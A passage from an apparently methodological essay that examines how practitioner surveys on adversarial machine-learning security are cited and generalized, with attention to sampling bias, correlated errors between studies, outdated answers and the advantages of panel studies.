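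The total of 28 isn't entirely certain either, since two of the paper's tables add up to 29. If a 29th organization's answer is missing, the range would be 76 to 90 percent. None of this changes the broad result, but the count is less exact than it looks when cited.

| Where | Claim |
|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, table of answers | 22 of 25 organizations don't secure their ML systems today |
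| Same paper, findings | 22 of 25 organizations lack the right tools and want guidance |
| Same paper, introduction | 25 of 28 organizations lack the right tools and want guidance |
| Same paper, abstract | Industry practitioners are not equipped to protect their ML systems or to detect and respond to attacks |
| Kakkad and colleagues | The majority of ML engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure ML systems |
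| Mink and colleagues | Most organizations protect themselves insufficiently |

Kakkad and colleagues turn a finding about organizations that lack tools into a claim about people who lack skills. Microsoft's team spoke to engineers and security staff but never counted how many of them lacked skills. Elsewhere in their paper, Kakkad and colleagues write that professionals in both fields lack the tools or knowledge to test AI frameworks thoroughly, this time without a number or a citation.

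A single remark can also turn into a claim about practitioners in general. One security analyst told the Microsoft team that AML looked futuristic. Grosse and colleagues later summarized the study as stating that AML is "generally perceived" as futuristic. They add that they can't confirm this and that the surveys were two to three years apart. A reader could easily conclude that practitioners used to find AML futuristic and have since changed their minds, but the evidence for the earlier view is one analyst's remark.

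Most of these shifts would disappear if authors cited the answers instead of the conclusion. They could write, for example, "In interviews published in 2020 with 28 mostly large organizations, 22 said that they did not secure their ML systems, three said that they did, and three gave no usable answer." This is longer than "industry lacks the right tools", but it includes the date, the unit of analysis and the question.

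### Few defenses even in security-minded samples

People sometimes defend generalizing to industry as a whole by noting that many of the samples consist of unusually security-minded respondents. They argue that if even these respondents report few defenses, the rest of industry must do worse.

The argument holds only if organizations with defenses are at least as likely to be sampled as those without. The share of the sample with defenses is then an upper limit on the industry's share, apart from chance and wrong answers. In Microsoft's study, three of 25 organizations (12 percent) secured their systems. Allowing for chance, the upper limit would be about 28 percent (the one-sided 95 percent bound), so a large majority of organizations would be unsecured.

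But a security-minded sample doesn't guarantee that this condition holds. Well-defended companies may be the ones that refuse to talk. The condition also requires security-minded companies to have more defenses, and the 2022 survey supports this only weakly. Respondents with AML knowledge did tick more measures, but Grosse and colleagues list no significant relation between an organization's field and its number of measures, so the survey provides no clear evidence that security companies had more.

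Security-minded companies can also differ from others in ways that make a practice harder for them. Assessors found mandatory code review for all projects in 35 percent of the BSIMM assessments since 2015. The rate among other companies could be higher, because the median BSIMM participant has 175 applications, while a start-up with a single application can review all its code fairly easily. The inference that other companies do less is more convincing for expensive activities, such as having outside specialists examine a system in depth, which assessors found in 13 percent of assessments.

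The comparison also depends on whether "worse" means having built fewer defenses or being less protected. Suppose 12 percent of security-minded companies have defended their own models, while none of the other companies have, but 20 percent of those others rent a model from a provider that defends it. The other companies have built fewer defenses, but a larger share of them is protected. This is plausible, since ten of the 28 organizations in Microsoft's study used ML as a service. But many of the security analysts in that study assumed that popular tools such as TensorFlow were already secure against AML attacks, so a company's trust in its supplier is poor evidence that the supplier has any defenses.

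The argument therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that few companies have built their own AML defenses, but much weaker support to the claim that most companies are poorly protected.

### Agreement between different samples

Another argument is that the studies recruited people in different ways and still reached similar conclusions. Any one sample might be biased, but it would be odd if they were all biased in the same direction.

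This is true if their errors are independent. Suppose each of k studies has an error with a typical size of τ, and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of c. The typical error of their average is

τ × √((1 + (k − 1)c)/k).

With seven studies and a typical error of 15 percentage points each, the average would be off by about 6 points if the errors were independent, and by about 11 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even a thousand such studies would leave the average off by 10.6 points.

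The errors in the practitioner studies are probably correlated. Nearly all the respondents were volunteers, and most worked in North America or Europe. Grosse and Bieringer worked together on three of the seven studies, and two of those took their attacks from Microsoft's ranking. Kakkad and colleagues also cite Microsoft's study as an inspiration.

Two studies can corroborate each other only if their questions also match. Low awareness in one study doesn't confirm missing tools in another. The closest match is between Microsoft's study, in which 22 of 25 organizations didn't secure their ML systems, and the interviews by Mink and colleagues, in which 20 of 21 practitioners had not implemented a defense. Microsoft's team and a job advertisement on Upwork reached very different people, so this agreement provides some corroboration.

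Both results could still make defenses look rarer than they are, for different reasons. Organizations that want better tools from Microsoft have a reason to stress what they lack, and data scientists may not know about defenses that their colleagues run. Agreement would be more convincing if the likely errors pointed in opposite directions, for instance if samples of security specialists and ordinary data scientists answered the same question and both reported few defenses.

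Studies can also seem to disagree because they asked different questions. The 2022 survey counts documentation as a measure, so its average of 2.9 measures doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that hardly anyone has a defense. Grosse and colleagues write that their results don't support Mirsky and colleagues' expectation that offensive AI would appear within 12 months. But offensive AI means attackers using AI against organizations, and Grosse and colleagues asked about attacks on the organizations' own AI systems, so both could be right.

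### Old answers and apparent trends

A recent paper can rely on old answers. Kakkad and colleagues discuss generative AI at length in their 2026 paper, but their recruitment dates back to 2023. Ten of their 12 respondents had worked with decision trees, nine with regression models and nine with neural networks. The answers may be a fair account of security around such models, but they can't show how companies secure the agents that came later.

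Newer maturity models include risks that the older questionnaires left out. The SANS Institute asks whether each AI agent has its own credentials and only the access it needs. The Cloud Security Alliance expects plans for responding to compromised agents and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. A company that did well on a 2022 list could do badly on a 2026 list without having changed anything. The BSIMM list also changes with every edition, so a company's scores on it aren't automatically comparable over time.

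Some findings stay accurate longer than others. If nobody at a company was responsible for defending its models in 2023, that may well still be true, because responsibility depends on how the company divides up its work. A finding about which attacks worry people could be out of date within months.

Separate samples from different years make poor evidence of a trend, because

observed change = true change + (later error − earlier error).

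Suppose awareness of AML rises by 5 percentage points between two surveys. The first survey recruited from a security community and overstated awareness by 10 points, while the second recruited more broadly and overstated it by 2. The observed change is 5 + (2 − 10) = −3, so awareness appears to fall.

Even careful assessments can be affected by changes in who takes part. Weir and colleagues found that BSIMM companies' use of activities that prevent vulnerabilities roughly doubled after 2015, while their use of activities that detect vulnerabilities rose by about 30 percent. Neither increase is likely to be due to chance, but different companies took part in different years. The researchers checked whether the participants' size and industry had changed and concluded only that the mix "may have remained more consistent" than before 2015.

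A panel study questions the same organizations repeatedly, which removes this uncertainty for those organizations. Seventy of the 211 BSIMM companies had more than one assessment. Between assessments, mandatory code review for all projects was among the five activities they most often adopted (20 percent) and among the five they most often dropped (13 percent). If both figures are shares of the repeat assessments, this practice changed in a third of them, whereas separate samples would have shown only a net rise of 7 percentage points.

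The repeat assessments also show that a company can drop security activities without becoming less mature. Weir and colleagues think that companies dropped some activities because developers had taken over responsibility for security, so the security group no longer had to enforce them. A simple count of activities would have recorded this as a loss of maturity.

A panel, which surveys the same people each time, needs fewer respondents to detect a change than separate samples do. If about 30 percent of respondents have a trait in both years and each survey has 139 people, the margin of error for the change is about 11 percentage points with separate samples. If the same 139 people answer twice and their two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the margin is about 5 points. Selection bias that stays the same also largely cancels out when the two years are compared, although it still distorts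 the estimate for each year.

A panel could also show which changes came first. Grosse and colleagues describe the relation between knowledge and concern as a chicken-and-egg problem, since knowing about attacks may make people worry, but worried people may also read more about attacks. Repeated answers from the same people would show whether knowledge usually rises before concern, and whether incidents usually come before protective measures. The order wouldn't prove a cause, but it could rule out some explanations.

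Practitioner panels would be difficult to run. Researchers can't easily follow up an anonymous survey, and because people change jobs, they would have to decide whether to follow the person or the company. Companies that stay in a panel may be the ones making progress. The first interview can also change the answers in the second, because somebody who learns about model stealing from a researcher will know about it next time. Researchers could estimate this effect by adding new companies in every round and comparing their answers with those of companies that took part before.
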